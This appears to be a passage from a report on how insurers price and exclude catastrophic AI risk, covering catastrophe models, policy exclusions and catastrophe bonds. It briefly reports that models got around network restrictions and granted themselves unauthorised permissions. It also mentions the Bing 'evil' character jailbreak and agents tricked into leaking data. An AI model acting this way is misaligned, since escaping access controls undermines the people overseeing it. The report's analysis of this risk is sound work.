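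| What the insurer learns | Premium per policy |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | $38,700 |
| λ is 0.85% instead of 1.7% | $36,300 |
| Ordinary claims are half as common | $33,700 |
| An event affects 15% of policyholders instead of 30% | $24,300 |

Halving λ saves the least because the insurer must hold capital for a full event whether it expects one every 59 years or every 118. The capital requirement stays the same as long as λ is above the percentile rule's 0.5% threshold.

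*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, predicts that insurance will help most with the operational risks of using AI, and less with the uncertainty about what developing frontier models might lead to. An insurer has to imagine possible disasters before it can price those larger risks.

### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model starts with an event set, which is a list of possible disasters. For each one, the modeller estimates the share of policies affected, the loss on each affected policy, and the probability that it happens this year. Multiplying the share by the number of policies and the loss per affected policy gives the size of the event, and adding up the probabilities of all the events gives λ.

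Three invented events could replace the single event in the running example. In each, the affected policyholders claim their full $1 million limit.

| Event | Yearly probability | Policies affected | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long outage at one provider | 1.0% | 20% | $2 billion |
| Faulty model update that gives wrong answers | 0.5% | 40% | $4 billion |
| Flaw in a protocol that most agents use | 0.2% | 55% | $5.5 billion |

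These add up to the same λ of 1.7% and expected loss of $51 million a year. But the chance of losing at least $4 billion is now 0.7%, so the insurer must hold capital for a loss that large to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years. The premium rises from $38,700 to about $46,700.

Now suppose another modeller thinks that the outage and the protocol flaw each have a probability of 0.6%. λ is still 1.7%, but the insurer would need capital for the $5.5 billion event, and the premium would be about $60,000. The two modellers would have to wait centuries for experience to settle their disagreement, because over 500 years the first expects an average of one protocol flaw and the second expects three.

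Each column needs its own evidence. Insurers can estimate the affected share by finding out which models and cloud services their customers use and running the joint tests described above. Past technology failures are a guide to losses, and Xu and colleagues list 31 public cases, including losses of $300 million each at the shipping company Maersk and at FedEx's TNT subsidiary in 2017. The NotPetya malware caused both, so an insurer should count them as one event but two estimates of what a firm can lose. Xu and colleagues do not use the list to estimate the probabilities, and it contains no comparable evidence for them.

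Past cyber incidents still have limited predictive value after 15 to 20 years of data, because the threats change so quickly, according to techUK (2026), a British technology trade association. Insurers had hoped that the risk would become easier to model as data accumulated. Leading cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems for weaknesses instead of relying only on old claims. These scans can show which companies are easy to attack, but not the yearly chance of an attack on thousands of companies at once.

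### The scenarios that exist for AI

CyberCube, where Laux and his co-authors work, sells catastrophe models to cyber insurers. Its existing models describe a cyber event in four parts: an attacker, a method, a shared technology through which the damage spreads, and the losses. Laux and colleagues argue that this is too narrow for AI, which can cause harm without an attacker and while working as designed. They propose six families of events.

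| Event family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a company builds or uses AI breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books |
| Output generation failure | AI gives a person bad information | Deloitte's partial refund for an Australian government report with invented citations |
| Automated decision failure | AI makes a bad decision and acts on it | The Hugging Face break-in |
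| AI physical perils | A bad decision causes physical harm | A $243 million verdict against Tesla after a fatal crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI or manipulate it | AI-assisted break-ins to over 600 security devices in at least 55 countries |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | Part of the AI supply chain fails or becomes unavailable | The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 |

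The families describe how AI causes harm but don't show how many firms it harms at once. Most of the examples affected one company, and even the $1.5 billion settlement would fall on the insurers of a single defendant. The break-ins and the Fable withdrawal are closer to common-cause events. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable three days after its release, so everyone who had started using it lost access at the same time, although the model had not broken down. Whether an insurer should count the withdrawal towards λ depends on how many customers had no other model on standby.

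The framework is most useful for finding silent cover. Laux and colleagues provide a grid of the six families against 11 types of policy, and the insurer marks each combination as covered, excluded or unclear. A faulty update might lead to claims under cyber, professional liability and product liability policies on the same day. An insurer that models only its cyber policies would underestimate the losses from that event even if it estimated the probability correctly.

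Insurers find it harder to learn how much each customer depends on AI. An outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not whether Claude drafts emails or approves payments. Questionnaires help, though Laux and colleagues expect even honest answers to be incomplete or soon out of date. Laux and colleagues attach no probabilities or modelled losses to the six families, so an insurer that adopts the framework has the start of an event set but must still estimate both.

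Trout and colleagues point out that losses could accumulate because agents depend on a few cloud companies as well as a few model providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing on which agents run, so firms that use different models may still fail together. Nobody systematically tracks what share of agents depend on the same provider, cloud service or data source, although insurers could start collecting this information from their own customers.

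Some failures would not appear on any map of suppliers. In 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an "evil" character and posted the results online. Bing then found those posts in web searches, which made the character easier to bring out again. Trout and colleagues worry that feedback among millions of agents could change the risk across a portfolio, but they say it is too early to estimate how often this will happen or how much it will cost.

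One proposal is for risk-modelling firms to develop formal AI scenarios that clearly define each event and estimate the 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year loss. Better data on suppliers would help modellers define the events and estimate the losses, but they would still need a probability to call something a 1-in-250-year loss.

### Where the $100 billion comes from

Trout and colleagues also warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. In their account, the damage would multiply because insurers would withdraw cover, businesses would stop adopting AI, regulators would react harshly and investors would pull out.

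The $100 billion figure is an assumption about the size of a loss. Trout and colleagues base the comparison on cyber scenarios and do not describe an AI event that would cause this much damage or give a probability for one. The figure is useful for asking whether insurers and governments could cope with such a loss, but insurers should not use it to calculate premiums as though it were an estimate.

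Their main historical comparison supports a much smaller multiplier. The 11 September attacks cost roughly $150 billion, or 2.7 times the $56 billion direct loss of life and property. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would cost the economy about $270 billion. An AI disaster could have wider effects, since AI companies account for about three-quarters of the American stock market's returns since ChatGPT's launch, by one estimate that Trout and colleagues cite. But reaching several trillion dollars would take a multiplier of 20 or more.

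Most of the lost output would not lead to insurance claims. A firm that cancels an AI project after somebody else's disaster usually has nobody to sue and no policy that pays. In the running example, the insurer owes at most $10 billion whatever happens to the economy. The scenario affects its premium only if it changes estimates of how many policyholders would claim or how likely the event is, or changes what investors charge for capital.

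### Asking experts for a probability

Neither tests nor scenarios supply λ, so the insurer has to ask experts to estimate it. This is called expert elicitation, and its result is the prior. Experts rarely think in terms of a gamma distribution, but an expert's answers to two questions are enough to construct one. The first is what rate they think λ is equally likely to be above or below, and the second is what rate they think it has only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

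Answers of 0.9% and 5.4% correspond to the unsure insurer's prior, with a = 0.5 and b = 25. The ratio of the second answer to the first, which is six here, determines a, and either answer then determines b. The confident insurer's prior, with a = 5 and b = 250, corresponds to answers of 1.9% and 3.2%.

When experts disagree, the insurer should record the disagreement, because it determines how far the estimate should move after an event. If one expert is sure that λ is 0.4%, another is sure that it is 3.6%, and the insurer trusts them equally, its estimate is 2% now and would rise to 3.3% after an event. An insurer that had written down only 2% as the agreed rate would have no reason to change it.

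The insurer can test experts with questions it already knows the answers to, such as how many long outages a provider had last year. It should give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the truth about as often as they claim. But someone who is good at estimating outages may still be bad at estimating disasters that have never happened. Ten experts who have read the same few reports also provide much less information than ten independent ones.

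How the insurer asks the question can matter as much as whom it asks. An expert who gives each of ten scenarios a 0.5% probability has implied a total of about 5%, but might say 2% if asked about all AI catastrophes together. The listed scenarios could overlap, or the overall estimate could leave some out. It is worth asking both ways and having the expert explain the difference.

Tests can still change the estimate once the insurer has a prior. In the earlier two-state model, the insurer put a 10% probability on being in a dangerous period, in which most leading models share a hidden flaw and λ is 10% instead of 1%. It therefore estimated λ at 1.9%. Suppose it commissions a search for flaws that affect every leading model. Experts think the search has an 80% chance of finding something serious in a dangerous period and a 20% chance in a normal one.

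If the search finds a serious flaw, the probability of a dangerous period rises to 31% and the estimate of λ to 3.8%. If it finds nothing, they fall to 2.7% and 1.2%. A year without a catastrophe would have lowered the estimate of λ only to 1.8%, so one good search could be more informative than several such years. But the 80% and the 20% are also expert judgements, and nobody can check them until investigators have identified some dangerous periods and seen how often the search detected them.

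## What insurers charge, limit and refuse

Insurers have had to decide whether and how to cover AI without a reliable estimate of λ, the rate of catastrophic failure. A few sell policies designed for AI, mostly with low limits. Others have prepared exclusions or left their older policies unchanged. Insurers publish much more about what they cover than about what they charge.

### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

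Leung and colleagues mapped the market in May 2026. They listed 55 ways AI can cause a loss, and 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen of the 26 offered AI cover, six were older types of policy, and six were exclusions, one of them only a forecast. For each of the 1,430 combinations of threat and product, three people independently judged from public documents whether the product covered the threat, excluded it or was silent about it. They used AI models to find sources but made the final decisions themselves, and settled disagreements by discussion.

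Leung and colleagues found cover in 243 combinations of product and threat, silence in 127 and exclusions in 91. In the other 969, the product was irrelevant to the threat or there was too little evidence to judge. Cover makes up 53% of the combinations with a known position. They treat this as an upper limit because they counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public materials named it, regardless of the contract's terms.

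The 53% figure also gives a start-up's policy the same weight as a cyber policy that thousands of firms hold. One start-up, AIUC, accounts for 44 of the 243 covered combinations. Covered combinations can therefore outnumber silent ones even if silent policies carry nearly all the money at risk.

Leung and colleagues then sorted the threats into four tiers.

| Tier | Example | Position of insurers |
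|---|---|---|
| Affirmatively insured | A model invents facts | Several advertise cover |
| Silent | An attacker runs up a firm's AI bill | Older policies might pay |
| Actively excluded | An architect relies on faulty AI-generated drawings | Some refuse, though others may sell cover |
| Outside conventional insurance | A model that many firms share fails | Nobody covers the combined loss |

The last tier contains two other threats. One is an agent that can read private data, take in content from strangers and send messages out. A criminal can trick such an agent into leaking the data, and removing any one of these abilities is a better remedy than insurance. The other is a company that lies about its use of AI, and liability policies have long excluded deliberate deception. Only the failure of a shared model is a new problem for insurers. The insured firms cannot prevent it, and its severity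 has no obvious measure like a hurricane's wind speed. A few policies might pay one firm's claim after such a failure, but none of the 26 products covers the losses that would accumulate across many firms.

A companion study matched the 55 threats to 3,054 public incidents. Seven products cover model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the study found no recorded incidents of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers may prefer to cover drift because they can measure it. But incident databases tend to miss slow failures, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that drift is rare.

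### Policies written for AI

Three of the specialist sellers have published limits.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Highest published limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than its developer guaranteed | $50 million |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents, such as invented facts and data leaks | $50 million |
| Armilla | Model errors and agent failures | $25 million |

Insurers often underwrite AI policies by simulating tasks and measuring how often the model fails, according to Hindustan Times. AIUC also ties its cover to an audit against its own standard. Munich Re backs guarantees that AI companies give their customers. Its premium rises with use, and each guarantee has its own limit. Regular reports should help Munich Re notice a cluster of failures early.

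None of these sellers appears to have published its premiums, and a limit is hard to interpret without the premium. A low limit is weak evidence that an insurer fears a common-cause event. If such an event makes 30% of policyholders claim in full, the insurer pays $3 billion whether it has sold 10,000 policies of $1 million or 200 policies of $50 million. An insurer worried about common-cause events has to cap the total cover it sells on each model. A low limit on each policy mainly protects it from an unexpectedly large claim by one customer.

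The contracts can also cover less than their limits suggest. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes some policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems the customer cannot explain. After an upgrade, a firm's policy could name a model the firm no longer uses. A policy that excludes unexplainable systems might not cover a frontier model at all.

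The largest developers want far more cover than these products offer. OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, and was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the amount was in dispute. Even $300 million was only 0.5% of the $60 billion that OpenAI had raised. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells that much.

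According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company but cannot price a failure that brings thousands of claims at once. This distinction is consistent with the theory. A policy for a major developer carries some of the second kind of risk, because an insurer that also covers the developer's customers may have to pay both if the developer's model fails.

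### The standard exclusions

Most American insurers use policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO's optional exclusions for generative AI took effect for commercial general liability policies, which businesses buy mainly to cover injuries and property damage. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of the three versions.

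| Form | Losses from generative AI that it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products already sold or work already finished |

CG 40 47 lets an insurer refuse a claim if the loss arose out of generative AI, even if AI did only a small part of the work. A builder who used AI for one estimate might lose cover for a later accident connected to that estimate. Exclusions of claims "for" an AI loss are narrower than exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI, as Bloomberg Law points out. Courts have yet to decide how far the broader wording reaches, according to the National Law Review.

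These forms would not exclude the losses that matter most in many common-cause events. If a faulty model leads banks to make bad loans, nobody is injured and no property is damaged, so the banks would claim on their professional liability or cyber policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. Verisk is considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents.

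Rosanes (2026) cites 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force by mid-2026, across every state except Minnesota, in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The number comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace that reviewed filings with state regulators up to 31 July. It found 4,078 records in total, including those not in force, according to Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

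The headline about thousands of policies overstates this evidence. A record is a filing that allows an insurer to use a form, and one filing might apply to every customer or to none. Trades Coverage counted by state, so a national insurer could account for dozens of records with the same exclusion. The records also cover professional liability and several other lines, although Bloomberg Law describes them all as general liability. But the review left out insurers that do not have to file their forms with state regulators, so the true number of exclusions is probably higher.

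Insurers often file forms they have no immediate plans to use. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, calls such a filing a "back-pocket tool". AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its AI exclusions, according to AI Central. A spokesman later said the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions at Verisk, did not know in July how many insurers were using them. Seven insurers made over 60% of the AI filings in the first months of 2026, so the large number of filings does not represent thousands of independent judgements about the risk.

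About 40% of these AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after another policy has reached its limit. They account for about the same share of exclusions of every kind in the data, including those for war and toxic chemicals. The pattern is therefore not specific to AI, although the analysts at Insuraviews who compiled the data concluded that insurers were protecting their highest layers first, as they might if they feared an AI catastrophe.

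Insurers and brokers disagree about whether exclusions help. Lam argues that without them, underwriters might refuse to insure some businesses at all. Nick Studer, who heads the insurance brokerage at Marsh, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would cause more disputes, and that Marsh would advise clients to buy cover elsewhere. Marsh is the world's largest insurance broker, and if enough clients leave, an insurer may decide to charge for AI risk instead of excluding it.

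### How much cover is silent

The claim that over 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in silent cover comes from the study by Trout and colleagues. AIUC produced the study with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Hindustan Times attributes the same figure to Aon. The two figures may share a source, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

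Some people in the industry reply that such warnings are overblown and are part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC gains if businesses fear that their older policies will not pay, and a broker may earn more by selling an extra policy. These incentives are a good reason to check the figure, but the critics have not offered an alternative estimate. A high share is plausible because specialist policies are new and few older policies exclude AI yet.

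The figure's implications for losses are less clear. Suppose insurers have sold 10,000 ordinary policies with limits of $1 million each, and ten specialist AI policies with limits of $50 million each. If exposure means the total of the limits, about 95% of it is silent, however unlikely the ordinary policies are to produce an AI claim. Silent cover could therefore account for a very large share of exposure but a small share of expected losses.

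Insurers dealt with a similar problem in cyber risk. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, Lloyd's of London required insurers to state clearly whether their property policies covered or excluded cyber losses. By then, businesses could buy separate cyber policies. Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policy for building contractors from insurers whose forms state regulators review. According to Semafor, cyber insurers lost heavily in the 2010s before they raised premiums and narrowed cover. Today's AI exclusions may therefore be a step towards a separate, priced market, although cyber insurers had more claims to learn from than AI insurers have now.

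Whatever its size, silent cover provides no evidence of what insurers think λ is, because they make no separate charge for AI.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement, which an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing warns that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be unable to insure a catastrophic AI incident.

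The National Law Review quotes a further warning that the market for AI insurance is "nascent and evolving", and that Anthropic may be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms or at all. Its existing policies may not be enough to pay for harm from misuse, from a model's own behaviour or from use in high-risk settings. According to Bloomberg Law, Anthropic also states that models have got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions they had not been granted.

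Companies often list many risks in these documents, partly because shareholders cannot easily claim that a company hid a risk it disclosed. Anthropic risks little by saying that insurers "may" lack capacity, and the statement would be true for almost any rate of catastrophic failure λ. The passages that CBS News and the National Law Review quote do not mention a policy limit or a premium.

Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the cost of insuring its directors and officers is rising, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. These promises can move a loss from many customers and their insurers to Anthropic, but they don't make the loss smaller.

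Despite the warnings, Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50 and then lost some of the gain, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, gives the same offer price and proceeds. Investors could have paid this much without thinking a catastrophe unlikely, because they can lose no more than they paid and may have expected very large profits if none occurred.

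Anthropic's finances help explain why it might buy little insurance even at a fair price. The largest limit in the table of specialist policies is $50 million. Anthropic could pay a claim of that size itself, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It could not count on all that money in a disaster, because it had also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly $70 billion of it within a year. Insurers do not offer the cover it most needs, which is for losses large enough to threaten its survival.

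According to Hindustan Times, insurers sell small policies partly to help developers reassure regulators and investors, because a policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it. A developer might therefore pay more than its expected loss and the insurer's loading would justify, in which case even a published premium would overstate the price of the risk.

### Capital costs, caution or unclear wording

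The theory predicts that insurers will limit or refuse cover that requires a lot of capital, as in the running example, where capital accounts for most of the premium. Kalinich's comments and the lack of any product for accumulated losses fit this prediction. The standard exclusions fit it less well, because they remove ordinary AI losses as well as losses shared by many customers. An insurer worried only about capital could exclude the shared losses and keep selling the rest of the cover at a much lower price.

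An insurer might still choose a broad exclusion because it could not reliably tell the two kinds of loss apart in claims. It might also refuse out of caution, like the reinsurers Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed. Or insurers may never have meant their older policies to cover AI and may now be clarifying the wording. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| What to compare | If capital is the reason | If caution is the reason | If unclear wording is the reason |
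|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes for similar firms using a popular model and a rare one | Popular model costs more | Little difference, or rare model costs more | Little difference |
| Which losses insurers exclude | Mainly failures that affect many customers | Anything involving AI | Losses the policy was never meant to cover |
| Quotes from a specialist and from an insurer with many other businesses | Specialist charges more | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |
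| Effect of a good audit of the customer | Small | Large | Small |

The last row is useful because an audit can show that a customer supervises its agents well, but cannot prevent the customer's provider from releasing a faulty update. The Insuraviews analysts expect insurers to restore cover for customers whose AI use is disclosed and auditable, which would suggest that insurers care a good deal about individual customers' mistakes. Leung and colleagues expect exclusions, or separate limits on total losses, for failures at a named provider. Those would be much clearer evidence that insurers are concerned about λ or the size of a common-cause event.

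To test these predictions, a regulator would need to know which policies contain an exclusion, what customers pay with and without it, which models those customers use, and how much cover each insurer has sold on each provider. Regulators could request these details along with the claims data that Leung and colleagues suggest they collect from insurers. The comparison would still be imperfect because large firms may prefer popular models and also face larger lawsuits, so they might pay more for reasons unrelated to accumulation.

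A survey could avoid that problem. Researchers could ask underwriters to price cover for the same imaginary firm, telling some that 5% of their existing customers use its model and others that 50% do. If the second group quoted much higher prices, accumulation would be the likely reason. Like those surveyed in the 1990s, the underwriters would have no money at stake, but they would have to name a price, which few insurers of AI have done in public.

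## Catastrophe bonds: cyber deals and proposals for AI

Insurers rarely publish what they charge for AI cover, but the trade press often reports what a catastrophe bond pays investors and its estimated expected loss. The bonds closest to AI liability are those that protect cyber insurers, which also worry that one flaw could affect thousands of customers at once.

### How the money moves

In a catastrophe bond, the company that wants protection (the sponsor) sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only for the deal. Investors buy bonds from the vehicle, which holds their money in safe assets as collateral. The bonds' coupon is the return on the collateral plus a spread, which comes from the premium the sponsor pays the vehicle. Investors get their principal back at maturity unless a disaster meets the trigger before then, in which case some or all of the collateral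 goes to the sponsor.

Because the money is set aside from the start, the sponsor does not have to worry that a reinsurer will go bankrupt in the same disaster. But every dollar of cover ties up a dollar of collateral, whereas a reinsurer can use the same capital to back both hurricane and AI policies. Brad Adderley of the law firm Appleby expects this to limit how much risk bond investors can take on from new data centres, according to Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026).

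In December 2025, the London insurer Beazley sponsored PoleStar Re 2026-1, a $300 million bond that was the largest cyber catastrophe bond up to that time. It protects Beazley until the end of 2028. It has an indemnity trigger, so the payout depends on Beazley's own losses. It also covers each occurrence separately, so Beazley cannot combine losses from several smaller events to exceed the threshold.

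The bond's three tranches cover different ranges of loss. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025) gives the terms, and Artemis' *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far* confirms the final spreads. The last row shows the spread divided by the modelled expected loss.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $140 million | $100 million | $60 million |
| Range of losses covered in part | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | $600 million to $1 billion | $500 million to $600 million |
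| Yearly chance that investors lose anything | 0.98% | 1.81% | 2.33% |
| Expected loss per year | 0.82% | 1.31% | 2.05% |
| Spread per year | 7% | 9% | 10.5% |
| Spread ÷ expected loss | 8.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |

If one event cost Beazley $1.2 billion, investors in classes B and C would lose everything and those in class A would lose half. Beazley would receive $230 million. For this cover, it pays a total spread of about $25 million a year, or 6.8 times the modelled expected loss of $3.7 million.

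### What the spreads pay for

The safest tranche has the highest ratio of spread to expected loss. A straight line through classes A and C gives

spread ≈ 4.7% + 2.8 × expected loss

The line predicts 8.4% for class B, which pays 9%. Investors seem to want several percentage points for tying up their money in a cyber bond, even if the expected loss is small. Three tranches of one bond are too few to establish a rule, but they show why it would be a mistake to apply one tranche's ratio to a bond with a different expected loss.

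These prices are close to those in the running example. Suppose the insurer with 10,000 AI policies sponsors a $300 million bond that pays in full after a common-cause event. With λ at 1.7%, the line gives a spread of 9.5%, or $28.5 million a year. The bond would reduce the insurer's expected claims by $5.1 million and save it $23.6 million in capital costs, a total of $28.7 million. The insurer would barely break even, so the bond would hardly change the premium.

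The insurer also couldn't replace much of its $2.95 billion of capital this way. Cyber bonds of the main tradable type provided $1.235 billion of cover at the end of 2025, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best, reported by Artemis.

With λ at 0.4%, the insurer would probably not sponsor the bond under the percentile rule. It would hold no capital for an event, so the bond would save it only about $1.2 million a year in expected claims. The spread would cost about $17 million if spreads followed the same line at such a low expected loss.

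The expected losses in the table come from a model built by RMS, now part of Moody's, and investors may not fully believe them. Most cyber incidents are too small to test such a model's predictions for this kind of bond. Mican notes in *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk* that insurers usually pay for these incidents out of earnings. A high spread could reflect both the cost of capital and investors' doubts about the model.

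Spreads can also fall without a change in risk. Beazley's September 2024 cyber bond paid 11.3 times its expected loss (Singh, 2024, *Beazley secures $210mn with third PoleStar Re cyber bond*). Gallagher Securities, which structured the 2026-1 deal, says investors had largely stopped charging extra for the novelty of cyber bonds by late 2025 (Artemis, *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*). Across all catastrophe bonds, the yield above US Treasury bonds fell from about 11% in early 2023 to about 6.5% in early 2026 as more investors arrived (Bloomberg, 2026, *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking*). Anyone who assumed a constant ratio of yield to expected loss would have concluded that expected losses had fallen by about 40%.

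### After Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at cyber tasks, so its release by Anthropic in spring 2026 could have shown how cyber bond investors respond to a more capable AI model. But prices for trades in these bonds after the release don't appear to have been published. *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital* describes Rule 144A, the American rule for sales to large institutions under which most of these bonds trade.

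Even a fall in cyber bond prices that spring would have been hard to interpret, because yields across the catastrophe bond market rose from about 8.8% at the end of December to almost 9.3% at the end of April. Artemis' *Cat bond market yield hits 9.3%* (2026) attributes this rise to a seasonal pattern. An investor would have to compare cyber bonds with other catastrophe bonds to isolate any effect of Mythos.

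The investment manager Man Group argued in July that existing cyber bonds should withstand the effects of Mythos because of their high thresholds and separate cover for each occurrence, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*. This argument is good if Mythos mostly leads to more small attacks, but weaker if a model finds one flaw that many criminals then exploit. Suppose ten gangs use the same flaw and each causes $300 million of losses for Beazley. Investors lose nothing if the contract treats these as ten occurrences, because none reaches the $500 million threshold, but they lose all their principal if it treats them as one occurrence with a $3 billion loss.

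No new cyber bond of this type had appeared in 2026 by about September. Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) reports that Brittany Baker of the modelling firm CyberCube attributed this to conditions in the wider insurance and reinsurance market rather than a lack of willing investors. Beazley returned on 23 November with a fifth bond, seeking at least $200 million, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026). Its final spread will be comparable with that of the 2025 deal if the two have similar expected losses and ranges of cover.

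### A coupon of 10% to 14%

Reti and Weil propose a similar bond for AI developers in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). The developer would be the sponsor, and investors would lose principal if its AI caused a defined catastrophe. Reti and Weil calculate the coupon as

coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6. Their formula multiplies the two and then adds the expected loss, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%, or five to seven times the expected loss. Class C of Beazley's bond has almost the same expected loss and pays 10.5%, so the range is plausible if the 2% is correct. But they did not derive the 2% from a catastrophe model.

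To estimate how much cover developers could buy, Reti and Weil suppose that five developers each pay $10 million a year. The combined $50 million would support $500 million of collateral at a 10% coupon, or about $350 million at 14%. Reti and Weil expect the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would require about ten times the annual payments at the same coupons.

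If the developers split the initial cover equally, each would get only $70 million to $100 million. Anthropic could easily pay that much from its own cash, so it has little reason to buy the cover unless a regulator or customer requires it.

Reti and Weil hope the bonds will also make developers safer. They would add a surcharge to each developer's coupon based on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of its safety practices. If better safeguards cut the expected loss from 2% to 1%, then with a multiple of 5, the coupon on $100 million of cover would fall from $12 million to $6 million a year. If the coupon instead followed the line through Beazley's tranches, the saving would be less than $3 million. Either amount is a weak incentive for a company of Anthropic's size, and nobody yet knows how much a better score would reduce the expected loss.

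### Working back from the coupon

An observer who knows the coupon and the multiple can reverse the formula:

expected loss = coupon ÷ (1 + risk multiple)

The table does this for a 12% coupon.

| Risk multiple | Implied expected loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 2.0% |
| 6 | 1.7% |

The observer sees only the coupon and has to guess the multiple. Reti and Weil cite a historical range of roughly 2 to 5, with higher values for risks that investors understand poorly. Reports on catastrophe bonds often use "multiple" for the whole ratio of spread to expected loss, which can cause confusion. Under that definition, a 12% coupon and a multiple of 6 imply an expected loss of 2%, rather than the 1.7% implied when the multiple counts only the spread above expected loss.

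The bond's expected loss also differs from λ. If half of all common-cause events met the trigger, and each of those cost investors 80% of their principal, an expected loss of 2% would mean a λ of 5%. A bond that covers one developer would provide even less information about λ for the whole industry.

### Letting developers write the trigger

Another academic proposal, for "AI risk bonds", would let each developer define the event that triggers its own bond. The rationale is that even developers cannot foresee everything their systems might do, so any standard list of disasters would soon be out of date. Auditors would rate the developer's safety processes and its chosen trigger, and investors would use these ratings to set the yield they demand. After a disaster, the collateral would go directly to victims.

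The proposal includes a model of how the risk investors perceive determines the yield they require. An investor puts one unit of money into either a safe asset, which returns r, or the bond, which returns R if it is not triggered and zero if it is. Both r and R include the principal, so a safe asset yielding 4% has r = 1.04.

The AI system has an impact Z, which is negative if it does more harm than good. The bond pays victims if Z falls to a threshold τ or below. Investors believe that Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean μ and a width set by s. The perceived chance of losing everything is then

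p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

The investor is averse to risk and values an amount of wealth w at 1 − e^(−aw), where a higher a means stronger aversion. In a competitive market, money moves between the two assets until they are equally attractive:

(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Solving this for the extra return on the bond gives

R − r = (1/a) × ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p × e^(ar))]

The table uses p = 1.7% and r = 1.04.

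| Risk aversion a | Extra yield investors require | Value of p above which no yield is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 35% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 12% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 4.4% |

Inferring p from the yield in this model is no easier than inferring the expected loss from a coupon. An extra yield of 6.5% implies that p is 3.3% if a is 1, but 0.8% if a is 3. The model also exaggerates the effect of risk aversion because it makes investors put all their money into one bond or buy none of it, whereas real funds spread their money over many bonds.

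A developer can lower the yield by raising μ, the amount of good investors expect its system to do. It can also disclose more about how the system behaves, which reduces s in the model. If disclosure cuts s by a fifth, p falls from 1.7% to 0.6%, and the extra yield falls from 6.5% to 2.2% when a is 2. These figures assume that investors learn nothing bad. If disclosure reveals a serious flaw, μ may also fall and the yield could rise.

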